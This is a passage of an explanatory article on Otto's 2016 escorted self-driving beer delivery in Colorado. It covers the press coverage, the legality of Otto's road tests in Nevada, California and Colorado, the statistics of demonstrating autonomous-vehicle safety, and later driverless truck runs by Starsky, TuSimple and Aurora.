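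In Savage's version, one of the escort vehicles broke away to stop a car that was driving erratically near the truck. Savage told the story to illustrate how dangerous human drivers are, but it also shows that the escort could remove a dangerous driver from the road before the truck had to respond to the driver. A truck in ordinary service would not have an escort to do this.

### The release, the film and the press

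The companies announced the run on 25 October, five days after it happened. They opened their release with the "world's first commercial shipment by self-driving truck" and thanked Colorado for its support, but did not mention the patrol cars, the tow trucks or the time of day. They also left out the date of the run, as the Associated Press pointed out in a story carried by WSVN, a Miami television station.

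Otto also released a film. KUNC described its central scene, in which the driver flips a switch, unbuckles his seat belt and leaves the seat while the steering wheel turns by itself. Raw Story called the film "an engagingly shameless piece of co-branding" and singled out its dramatic shots of the beer-can factory and drone footage of the truck on the interstate. In one scene, Martin sits in the passenger seat and reads what looks like a clothing catalogue.

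Werthmann noticed that the film showed the truck driving in daylight. The delivery took place at night, so at least some of the footage came from another drive. When she raised this with Bhatt, he said it was a legal grey area and that he could not tell Otto not to do it. He also called the escorted run a "one-time thing" and said that Colorado's drivers did not need to look out for trucks with nobody at the wheel. If the seat was also empty in the daylight scenes, Otto had already run the truck that way at least twice. As with Tesla's video of the same month, an accurate caption would have kept viewers from taking the film as a record of the delivery.

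News organisations differed most in how they treated the escort. CNNMoney opened with it, joking that the beer had received an escort "worthy of a president", before reporting the claim of a first delivery. Reuters led with "the first real-world commercial use of autonomous trucking" and mentioned several paragraphs later that the state patrol had monitored the drive. Bloomberg put the police cruiser in its second paragraph and called the delivery "mostly a stunt", meaning that Otto wanted to prove it could put an automated truck on a public road. In the same article, Otto's Lior Ron similarly said the aim was to show that the "basic building blocks" existed, while the hardware and software were still in development.

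Local coverage was mixed. Werthmann, in Denver, asked about the law, counted the patrol units and questioned the film. KUNC, which broadcasts in northern Colorado, led with a "first-of-its-kind" trip, then asked what would happen to truckers' jobs. It reported that the patrol had monitored the run but did not mention that a convoy had surrounded the truck. KQED reported the run as the world's first commercial shipment by self-driving truck and did not mention the police.

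Otto does not seem to have hidden the escort from reporters. Ron told Bloomberg that the company had worked with Colorado to arrange police supervision. But the most detailed descriptions of the escort came from reporters who had spoken to Bhatt, and reporters who relied on the companies' announcement had little reason to ask about a convoy.

Most articles repeated the claim that the trip was a "first", with varying degrees of caution. The Associated Press attributed the claim to Anheuser-Busch, and Transport Topics wrote that Otto "called" the trip the world's first. Peltz, in the Los Angeles Times, stated the claim as fact. Consumerist's *autonomous trucks* described the run as a "ceremonial delivery".

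The companies' claim was fairly narrow. Their executives told Reuters that this was the first revenue-generating load to travel by automated truck. That is compatible with a police escort and a driver in the cab, and it does not imply that a second load would follow. Trucks had steered themselves on highways before, and Raw Story wrote that only the delivery was a milestone. Otto had filmed a truck with an empty driver's seat in Nevada earlier that year. In Colorado, for the first time, a customer supplied the freight and paid for the trip. For Otto's engineers, the useful difference was that somebody else had loaded the trailer, and Ron told Transport Topics that the company wanted to see how the truck would perform with such a load.

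The phrase was misleading mainly because "commercial" can also describe a technology that is ready for sale. Otto encouraged this reading in its announcement, which Peltz quoted. The company wrote that anyone who saw a truck with nobody in the front seat would know that it was "highly unlikely to get into a collision", but one uneventful night could not establish that. The companies also wrote in their release that the days of self-driving long-haul trucks "are here now", then immediately added that the opportunities would open up over the next few years.

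Electrek (2016) concluded from the empty seat that Otto's system was capable of Level 4 driving. Hernandez also called the run a Level 4 demonstration. The label may be correct as a statement of intent, but a driver's decision to leave the seat does not show that the truck could have stopped safely by itself after a fault. No such fault seems to have occurred that night.

### From the purchase to the shutdown

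Otto's forecasts varied with the level of automation. Electrek reported that the company hoped to see its system in commercial use as early as 2017, with drivers still playing an important part. Transport Topics' *Almost Driverless Trucks Are Coming Soon, Say Panelists* reports that, in the month of the beer run, Otto co-founder Anthony Levandowski told a meeting of the American Trucking Associations that Level 5 trucks, which could drive anywhere, were 20 to 30 years away. Daniel Murray, vice-president of research at the institute that confirmed the Guinness record, had expected to wait 15 to 20 years for automated trucks in commercial use. After seeing Otto's truck, he expected them within five, according to Sabin.

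Uber had meanwhile put Levandowski in charge of its whole self-driving programme. He had come from the Google project that became Waymo, and Waymo sued Uber, claiming that he had taken its lidar trade secrets for use at Otto and Uber. Uber fired him during the dispute.

Uber and Waymo settled in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth $244.8 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, according to *Uber Puts the Brakes on Self-Driving Truck Program That Spurred Lawsuit* (Fleishman, 2018). The shares were worth more than a third of the price reported for Otto. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, did not concede that Uber had received any trade secrets. By April, Otto's other three founders had left as well.

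The lawsuit concerned the origin of Uber's sensor designs, not how well the truck drove. Uber closed the truck programme at the end of July 2018, 21 months after the beer run, saying it wanted its self-driving division to concentrate on cars. It did not cite the truck's performance. The division was under pressure because one of its test cars had killed a person in Arizona that March, and Uber had resumed driving on public streets only the week before the closure. Uber offered the truck team other jobs or severance pay.

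Uber Freight, which matched truckers with loads, continued because it did not depend on automated driving. Uber also kept its relationships with truck manufacturers and left open the possibility of returning to self-driving trucks.

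## Were Otto's road tests legal?

Whether Otto's road tests were legal depends on the state, and no court ruled on them. Nevada had detailed rules for testing self-driving vehicles, California had rules that excluded heavy trucks, and Colorado had none. Otto ran trucks with an empty driver's seat in Nevada and Colorado, and with a driver at the wheel in California.

### Nevada, May 2016

In May 2016, five months before the beer run, Otto posted a video of one of its trucks driving on Interstate 80 outside Reno with nobody at the wheel. *Driverless trucks tested in Nevada* (Michalsky, 2016) reported that the truck had "no one on board", but Otto said an engineer was in the back.

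In 2011, Nevada became the first state to pass a law on self-driving vehicles. The law required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for testing and to restrict tests to specified areas. The rules took effect in March 2012. According to the trucking news site CDLLife, Otto needed a special permit, proof of 10,000 miles of earlier testing, a $5 million bond, two qualified drivers in the front seats and red licence plates.

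The official wording on seats was slightly looser. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' 2011 draft, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles*, required one person in the driver's seat and the other beside them. The final version, *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), still required two trained people on board, both monitoring the system, but did not specify their seats. One of them, the operator, had to sit where he or she could take complete control of the steering, throttle and brakes. The department could approve exceptions in advance.

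The state also got some information through licensing. An applicant had to demonstrate its system to the department, fit a recorder that would preserve sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, and report crashes and traffic citations within ten business days. Otto avoided these requirements by driving without a licence.

The fees were small, at $100 for the application and $12 for a set of plates. The 10,000-mile requirement was probably a bigger obstacle for a company that had launched in January. At 55 miles an hour, a single truck would need about 182 hours, or 23 eight-hour days, and the rules required a variety of roads, weather and times of day. The miles also had to be driven in autonomous mode, which Otto could not easily have done at home because California did not allow such tests with heavy trucks.

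In a Backchannel investigation quoted by CDLLife, journalist Mark Harris reported that Otto went ahead with the drive "despite a clear warning" from the DMV that it would violate the state's regulations. One official later called the drive "illegal" and threatened to shut down the department's self-driving programme. According to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed*, which summarised Harris's findings, Otto had decided that a month of licensing, modification and testing would take too long.

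Otto was not penalised because Nevada had not created a penalty. The state's 2015 statutes on self-driving vehicles, as listed in Justia's *Chapter 482A* (2015), contain no section on penalties. Under the 2012 rules the department could suspend or revoke a testing licence, but Otto did not have one. The department could also refuse to consider a later application from a company that had broken the rules, which would have affected Otto only if it later applied to test legally. Anthony Levandowski, Otto's co-founder, had helped to shape these rules while he worked for Google.

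Engadget concluded that the gamble had paid off because Uber bought Otto a few months after the film appeared. The timing does not show how much the film affected the price. Uber was also buying engineers and technology, and could have assessed both itself.

In March 2017 Terri Albertson, the DMV's director, asked state legislators for the power to penalise companies that tested without approval. "Currently we do not" have that power, she said, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017). The legislature granted it that June, in a bill backed by a coalition that included Uber. The maximum fine is $2,500, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*, an amount that would hardly have deterred Otto. The same law allows a company to test a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle with nobody on board if the vehicle can bring itself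 to a reasonably safe state after a failure.

### Can a person operate a truck from the back of the cab?

Otto defended the Nevada drive by saying it had not really been a test of full autonomy, because the engineer in the back was monitoring the truck. This argument presumably relied on the state's definition of autonomous technology. Justia's *NRS 482A.025* (2015) defines it as technology with the capability to drive a vehicle "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Otto could argue that a truck monitored by a person was not autonomous in the legal sense and needed no licence.

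Ryan Calo, who taught robotics law at the University of Washington, doubted that this would survive a challenge. In remarks to Harris quoted in Stanford CIS's *How Otto defied Nevada and scored a $680 million payout from Uber*, he asked whether monitoring counts "if you're not in the driver's seat". Calo pointed out that customs often inform the law, and that other companies testing such vehicles, including Google and Tesla, kept a person behind the wheel.

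Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that even if Otto was right that the self-driving law did not apply, ordinary traffic law still did. Otto's argument would have meant that the truck had a human driver who was not in the driver's seat. A person using a laptop or phone while supposedly driving might break the rules on distraction, and the highway patrol could "very readily conclude" that running a big rig with nobody at the wheel was reckless.

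The wording of Nevada's statutes creates further problems for Otto. The definition concerns what the technology can do, which doesn't change when a person watches it. Justia's *NRS 482A.070* (2015) also required the operator in any test to monitor the vehicle. If monitoring exempted a vehicle from the law, every test that met this requirement would be exempt, and nobody would have needed a testing licence.

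The definition of "operator" does not support the defence either. Under the 2012 rules, the operator was whoever switched the system on, even if that person was not in the vehicle. The engineer in the back could therefore have been the truck's operator and answerable for its traffic offences. But the rules dealt separately with where the operator had to be. A vehicle certified to run without its operator on board could do so, but during a test the operator had to be seated in a position to take "immediate manual control". Someone in the back of a moving truck has to climb into the front seat first, so Otto's Nevada drive almost certainly broke the law.

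### California, 2016 and 2017

California had required permits for testing self-driving vehicles since September 2014, but it did not issue them for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. A highway tractor weighs more than that even without a trailer. Otto could therefore legally test its trucks on the state's roads only if they did not count as autonomous vehicles.

According to The IT Law Wiki, the regulations excluded driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, as long as the features, alone or together, could not drive the vehicle "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Otto told the California DMV and the highway patrol that its trucks could not drive themselves "in California", according to *Otto’s robot trucks face questions about legality in California*, a press report that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reposted. Yet that August,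 according to the same report, Otto had taken reporters on short rides in San Francisco, and the driver had told them that the truck drove itself some of the time.

The rides alone do not show whether the tests were legal, because a passenger would find it hard to tell a self-driving system from a good combination of cruise control and lane keeping while the driver watches the road. A document that Otto gave Colorado's transportation department before the beer run was more damaging. It described the company's self-driving tests in the San Francisco area and became public through a records request. Consumer Watchdog claimed that the papers "clearly describe illegal testing", according to a Trucks.com report on Consumer Watchdog's website. The group asked the DMV to revoke the trucks' registrations and seek charges against the company and its executives.

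Otto replied that it tested different levels of technology in different states, in accordance with each state's law. That might explain the words "in California" in its statement, since a company can disable software before a truck crosses a state line. The reply would be a good defence if Otto had removed the trucks' ability to drive without supervision. If the trucks had the same software as in Colorado and a driver was watching it, Otto was relying on the monitoring argument again, though this time with the person in the driver's seat.

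The DMV said it was looking into the complaint. In January 2017 Harris asked the highway patrol for all its communications with Otto, and the patrol found one document (Harris, 2017, *CHP and Otto*). That May, Uber was still telling the state that the truck had not operated as an autonomous vehicle (Quimby, 2017, *Uber fires star engineer, tells California it’s not violating autonomous driving laws*).

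Uber had meanwhile made much the same argument for its cars. On 14 December 2016, it began a self-driving service in San Francisco with 16 Volvos, without the $150 testing permit. Uber held that the cars did not qualify as autonomous because a person would always be supervising them directly, according to The Drive's *Drive Wire for December 22, 2016* (2016). The state rejected this, and the dispute lasted a week.

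The DMV ended the dispute on 21 December by revoking the registrations of all 16 cars because, KQED reported, it said they were "not properly marked as test vehicles". This worked because an unregistered car cannot legally use the road, whatever its software does. It also meant that nobody had to rule on the meaning of "monitoring", although the DMV's demand for test markings implies that it considered the cars to be test vehicles.

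Jean Shiomoto, the DMV's director, invited Uber to apply for a permit and promised to speed up the application. The state thought approval could take less than three days. Uber instead said it was looking for somewhere else to use the cars and would work for "workable statewide rules" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). Uber later brought the cars back to San Francisco but said they would not drive themselves.

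### Colorado, October 2016

Colorado had no law on testing self-driving vehicles, so Shailen Bhatt, the head of the state's transportation department, would say only that Otto's beer run was "not illegal".

Smith's question about which law applies instead is as relevant in Colorado as in Nevada. Colorado's ordinary traffic rules still covered the truck, and a trooper who saw it traveling at 55 miles an hour with an empty driver's seat might well have called that reckless driving. That was unlikely on the night of the delivery, because the state patrol had approved the plan and was driving alongside. But the patrol's approval was not a legal ruling that a driver may leave the seat, and it would not have bound a court if the truck had hit someone. It also did not clearly cover the daylight scenes in Otto's film, which Bhatt called a legal grey area.

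### Loopholes or unclear rules?

Otto and Uber had some reason to complain about the rules, which legislators had written before anyone knew what the vehicles would look like or who would run them. Steven Hill, the head of Nevada's economic development office, told the March 2017 hearing that the 2011 law had focused on individuals using their own self-driving vehicles. Officials disagreed about whether the law also allowed a business to run one with nobody at the wheel. In California, a truck developer could not get a permit no matter how safe its system was.

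In Nevada, though, this uncertainty concerned commercial use, and the rules for tests were clear. Otto broke them to save about a month, and it could not have misunderstood them if, as Harris reported, the DMV had warned it beforehand. Truck makers could also comply with the rules. Daimler obtained a Nevada permit for its Freightliner truck in 2015 after giving officials detailed information about its safety systems and driver training, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. By March 2017 eight companies held licences to test in the state.

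Uber's argument about its cars was better, because a person sat at the wheel and the definition mentioned monitoring. It was still weak, because California's ordinary testing permit was for vehicles with a safety driver, so the state plainly did not think that supervision made a permit unnecessary. The cost and delay of getting a permit were also too small to explain a week of defiance. A permit would have required Uber to file yearly disengagement reports, which might have been a stronger reason to avoid one, although Uber did not cite it.

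Otto's California tests are the hardest to judge because their legality depends on what the software could do on those roads, and neither the company nor the state published evidence that would settle this. The ban on heavy vehicles also gave Otto a reason to understate its trucks' abilities to the DMV, since describing them as self-driving would have meant ending tests near its headquarters. Yet customers and investors were interested in the trucks only because they were self-driving.

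## What can a single successful run show about safety?

Otto's truck covered 120 miles without a crash, and according to the companies, the driver never had to intervene. How much this shows about the truck's safety depends on how likely a dangerous truck would be to do the same.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has the same small probability of failure, F, in every mile, and a failure in one mile has no effect on the next. "Failure" can mean a crash, a death or a moment when the driver had to take over, as long as the meaning stays fixed. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For small F, this is approximately e^(−nF), where e is about 2.718.

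A run without failures is evidence against any failure rate that would have made such a run unlikely. By convention, researchers often rule out rates that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of F per mile, the probability of n miles without a failure is e^(−nF), which equals 0.05 when nF is about 3. At 95% confidence, n failure-free miles therefore rule out only rates above about 3/n failures per mile.

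For the 120-mile beer run, 3/120 is an average of one failure every 40 miles. A truck with that failure rate would have had a 5% chance of finishing the run without a failure. A truck that averaged one failure every 100 miles would have had a 30% chance, so the run does not rule out that rate.

The 95% means that a truck with a rate worse than the limit would have failed this test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the truck is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what was known about the truck before the test.

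### Comparing the truck with human drivers

Mihelic's *Who will celebrate the 1-million-mile safe autonomous truck driver?* gives American trucks a rate of about 1.5 reported crashes per million miles, citing federal data for 2022. FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025) supports this figure. It lists 5,837 large trucks in fatal crashes, 120,000 in injury crashes and 410,000 in crashes that only damaged property, over 331 billion miles. That is 1.6 trucks per million miles, and the crash rate is slightly lower because some crashes involve two trucks. NHTSA estimates that 528,177 large trucks were in police-reported crashes in 2023, which gives about the same rate.

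The formula then gives the chance that trucks of very different quality would complete the beer run without a crash.

| True crash rate | Average distance between crashes | Chance of 120 clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 670,000 miles | 99.98% |
| 10 times worse | 67,000 miles | 99.8% |
| 100 times worse | 6,700 miles | 98.2% |
| 1,000 times worse | 670 miles | 83.5% |
| 10,000 times worse | 67 miles | 16.5% |

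A truck a thousand times more dangerous than a human driver would probably also have completed the delivery. If someone had thought before the run that the truck was equally likely to be that dangerous or as safe as a human driver, the success should have raised their probability that it was as safe as a human from 50% to about 54%.

A truck would need about 2 million crash-free miles to rule out a crash rate worse than the human one. That is nearly 17,000 beer runs, or four years of nonstop driving at 55 miles an hour. In 2025 the haulage company J.B. Hunt honoured 54 drivers with at least 2 million crash-free miles, according to Mihelic. But a driver with an average crash rate has a 5% chance of getting that far by luck, so a company with many drivers may have some average ones who do.

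Fatal crashes are much rarer. FMCSA's rate of 1.76 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million miles would require 170 million miles without one.

These points were already known in 2016. Goodall (2014) had calculated in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that an automated heavy truck would need to drive 2.6 million miles without a crash, or 241 million without a fatal one, to show an advantage over human drivers. These figures are higher mainly because Goodall used a 99% confidence level.

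### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in the year of the beer run. It starts from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving vehicles had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years. Reported crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same test for crashes would require only 1.6 million miles without one, which the fleet could drive in a month.

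These are minimum figures because they assume nothing goes wrong. Proving that the vehicles are better than people takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet really has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, the expected number of deaths is about 3.0 with human drivers and 2.4 with the fleet, a difference too small to detect. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10, its square root, through chance, so a gap of 25 would usually be detectable.

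Kalra and Paddock turn this into a formula. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's rate, the required distance is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements take many more miles to prove than large ones. Proving a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, about 500 years of driving for the 100-car fleet, and proving a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

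The time needed to drive the required distance depends on the size of the fleet. On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones called a related calculation of 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driven for an hour each working day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a small fleet suits the RAND researchers' question of whether to allow mass operation at all. A company cannot justify putting 100,000 cars on the road with miles those cars have not yet driven. Jones's point does apply once a large fleet is in service and its crash record can be compared with that of human drivers.

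### Adding what engineers already know

The RAND calculation uses no information about a vehicle except its mileage. Lorenzo Strigini, a professor at City St George's, University of London, considers this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood applied Bayesian inference, which updates a prior level of confidence as evidence arrives, to a similar problem in aviation. They found that flying an airliner before certification added almost nothing to confidence that accidents would occur less than once per billion hours.

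*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to self-driving cars. An assessor first states how confident they are that the car meets an engineering goal, such as a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. That confidence might come from a backup system that stops the car safely and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

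The assessor does not have to say how likely every other possible death rate is, because the method assumes the least favourable case. It assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than a human driver, which would be very hard to detect by test driving.

Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, which is odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% confident requires odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death have to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

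The same method applies to the beer run, using crashes instead of deaths. If an assessor had started with odds of 9 to 1 that Otto's truck was 100 times safer than a human driver, 120 miles without a crash would have raised those odds to about 9.002 to 1.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the prior confidence is justified. A 90% chance that a new system is 100 times safer than people is a bold claim, and a company has an incentive to make it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to support such strong beliefs. Their method at least requires a company to state its assumption so that others can challenge it.

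### Why a demonstration is worth less than its mileage

These calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive in service. Otto chose an interstate on a clear night with little traffic. IIHS's *Large trucks* describes interstates as the safest roads, so a human driver would probably have had fewer than 1.5 crashes per million miles there. Showing that the truck matches that driver would therefore take more than 2 million crash-free miles. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) adds that national averages are often a poor comparison for automated vehicles because vehicle ages and crash definitions also differ.

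The escort changed the traffic around the truck. Drivers tend to be careful around four patrol cars, and the tow trucks had already checked the route for parked vehicles. A failure rate measured under those conditions applies to the whole convoy and is weak evidence about a truck travelling alone.

Unreported attempts can make a clean run almost meaningless. A truck that fails on average once every 40 miles has only a 5% chance of completing a given 120-mile run, but in 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of completing at least one, which the company can then film. Nothing suggests that Otto made repeated attempts like this on the night of the delivery. A complete log of its rehearsals could have helped its case. For example, 200 trips without an intervention would have totaled 24,000 miles and ruled out a rate above one intervention per 8,000 miles.

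Software changes also weaken the evidence from incident-free miles, because an older version drove them. Otto had altered its system only weeks before the delivery. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that updates its software after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. They calculated that the new version must drive about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged vehicle to a new city.

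One successful run is enough to show that a truck can drive itself on a public interstate with nobody in the driver's seat. The Otto run also showed that the truck did not need human intervention every few miles under those conditions. This was a modest standard even then. By 2013, according to Goodall, people close to Google's project said that its cars could drive 50,000 miles on freeways without intervention.

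### Why disengagement counts mislead

Crashes are too rare to measure quickly, so one alternative is to count something more frequent, such as disengagements. California's last annual disengagement reports, released in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026).

The safety driver's habits can badly distort the disengagement count. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches them all, the company reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles. If a bored driver misses half of them, the reported rate falls by half, even though the car is no better and the road is more dangerous.

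Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, people trust it more and watch it less closely, so they may become slower to notice its remaining mistakes. A falling count of driver takeovers is also weak evidence about the latest version. An update can introduce a serious fault even after years of steady improvement, and the fault will not show up in the trend until something goes wrong. If regulators reward low counts, companies also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

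More detailed records would help. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks the driving software's plans and intervenes when it detects danger. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. Classifying the failures is difficult because, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation.

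California's 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with reports on narrower categories of events. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, and when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a human driver. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. Sensors can measure braking, but someone must still judge whether a system failure caused a takeover, so takeover reports may have some of the same problem as disengagement reports.

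### Simulation and track tests

Simulation seems to make it possible to test over enough miles. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated miles would almost have been enough to show a 20% reduction in deaths if they were as good evidence as real ones.

Simulations are only as good as their models of traffic, weather and sensors. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn't Tech. It's Safety Validation* (2026), Stefan Heck, the chief executive of Nauto, which makes AI safety systems for vehicle fleets, said that "you can only simulate things that you've thought of". He gave the example of a Waymo car that floodwater washed into a creek because its software could not deal with flooded roads. Simulating more miles of dry road would not have exposed this weakness.

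Engineers can stage situations, called scenarios, on a test track or run them in a simulator. By repeating one scenario, such as a car cutting in front of the truck, with different speeds and gaps, they can produce more close calls in an afternoon than a truck would meet in months of ordinary driving.

To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. If a truck mishandles 1% of cut-ins and meets one every 10 miles, it will fail about once in 1,000 miles because of cut-ins. If it meets one every 10,000 miles, it will fail about once in a million miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that current practice often fails to connect test results to these frequencies. Without that connection, a company can test every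 scenario on its list and still not know how much risk remains or have a sound rule for deciding when to stop testing.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a vehicle much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Scenario tests may find many such faults but miss a few that cause frequent failures and that ordinary driving would soon reveal. The paper's models show that neither approach is always better, so a developer has good reason to use both.

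### How a safety case works

No single kind of evidence is sufficient, so a developer has to combine several in a safety case, which explains how they fit together. The details vary between companies, but the steps are roughly as follows, with a vehicle parked in the truck's lane as the example.

1. The company states its claim and the conditions that it covers. It might claim that on a particular stretch of interstate, in dry weather, the truck will crash no more often than a human driver.
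2. Engineers list the hazards, including the parked vehicle. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, they rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. An empty driver's seat makes the last rating worse.
3. They divide the main claim into smaller ones that they can check. The sensors must detect the parked vehicle far enough away, the software must recognise it as an obstacle, and the brakes must stop a loaded truck in the remaining distance. Each part could break, or could work as designed and still not be good enough, as when a camera cannot make out a dark trailer at night. A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings.
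4. They attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as brake measurements, track tests, simulations at many speeds and logs from road tests.
5. Reviewers look for reasons why the evidence might not support the claim, which specialists call "defeaters". The track tests may have used an earlier version of the software, for example, or only brightly coloured cars. The company then has to find better evidence or narrow its claim.
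6. The company revises the case whenever the software, the route or the evidence changes.

California's DMV requires companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but does not ask for all of the evidence, which can be long and highly technical. It also lets each company choose its engineering standards because no single standard covers automated driving. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, the case must cover the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. That is much broader than a mileage count, but officials are judging the company's own account of its evidence, which can be persuasive even when the tests were weak.

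Without the safety case, California's mileage requirement would not be enough to show that a heavy truck is as safe as one driven by a human. The state requires 500,000 test miles with a safety driver, only 100,000 of which must be driven in California. Even if all 500,000 were free of crashes, they would rule out only crash rates above 6 per million miles, which is four times the human rate.

A company can also start with a few vehicles and add more as they accumulate miles without incident. This limits the harm if the original safety argument turns out to be wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe research on this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping".

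Precautions outside the vehicle can also be evidence of safety. Otto could reasonably have argued that its truck was unlikely to hit a parked vehicle because two tow trucks had just checked the road, but that argument would have applied only to trips where tow trucks checked the road first.

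## What evidence have trucks and cars without a driver produced since?

In June 2019, Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sent a truck along the Florida Turnpike with nobody on board. The truck merged from a rest area, changed lanes and covered 9.4 miles at about 55 miles an hour. Starsky planned to have software drive on the highway and people in an office steer the truck remotely at the start and end of each trip.

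Unlike on the beer run, nobody could have climbed into the driver's seat, so the software or a remote driver had to handle any fault. That made the run driverless and harder to prepare. It was also much shorter, and by the 3/n rule, 9.4 miles without a failure exclude only trucks that fail more often than about once every three miles.

Starsky closed less than a year later. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained why in an essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He wrote that the company had put much of its effort into finding out what could go wrong and making the truck cope with it, but investors were more interested in new features. A competitor could show them a new manoeuvre, while a truck that had become less likely to fail looked the same as before. Seltz-Axmacher also blamed bad timing and the slow progress of machine learning. His complaint is plausible, though as the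 company's founder he is not a neutral witness.

### TuSimple's run and its crash

On 22 December 2021 TuSimple, a San Diego company, ran a truck about 80 miles from a rail yard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution centre near Phoenix. The night trip took about an hour and 20 minutes. According to the company, nobody was on board and nobody steered remotely. The truck also drove itself on the streets at either end, which Otto had left to its driver.

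Like Otto, TuSimple used an escort. One of its vehicles drove ahead to look for hazards, and another followed and could signal the truck to stop safely. Police vehicles stayed about half a mile behind. This escort was looser than the one in Colorado, so other drivers were probably less aware of it. But the company could still have learned of a hazard in the road before the truck reached it. Also, 80 miles is too short to rule out a failure rate of one every 27 miles.

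The following April, another TuSimple truck suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. This truck had a safety driver and an engineer on board, and neither was hurt. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had not properly rebooted the system before switching it on, and that the truck had then carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, but outside engineers said the software should have rejected any command even a fraction of a second out of date.

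The engineers' criticism matters more for safety, since people will sometimes restart a computer incorrectly. The missing check mattered only after a particular mistake, so 80 uneventful miles could not reveal it. TuSimple closed its American business at the end of 2023.

### Aurora's paid service in Texas

Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving division, started a regular driverless truck service in Texas at the end of April 2025. It carried customers' freight between Dallas and Houston, at first only by day and in clear weather. The trucks had covered more than 20,000 miles by the end of June, according to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). In July the company had three driverless trucks and began running them at night (Aurora, 2025).

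Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers to return to the cab a couple of weeks after the launch. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that its system did not need them. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its automated trucks.

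Aurora continued to describe these miles as driverless. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) refers to future "driverless operations without a partner-requested observer", which implies that operations with an observer are driverless too. By the stricter meaning, they are not driverless if the observer could take over. The distinction matters for the safety record because an observer could brake in time to prevent a crash that the software would otherwise have caused.

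Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 (Aurora, 2026) and more than 370,000 by April. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives 440,000 by June. Aurora counted no collisions "attributed" to its system in either of its reports. If that is treated as a crash-free record, the 3/n rule gives the following limits.

| Date | Aurora's total miles | Crash rates ruled out, per million miles |
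|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20,000 | above 150 |
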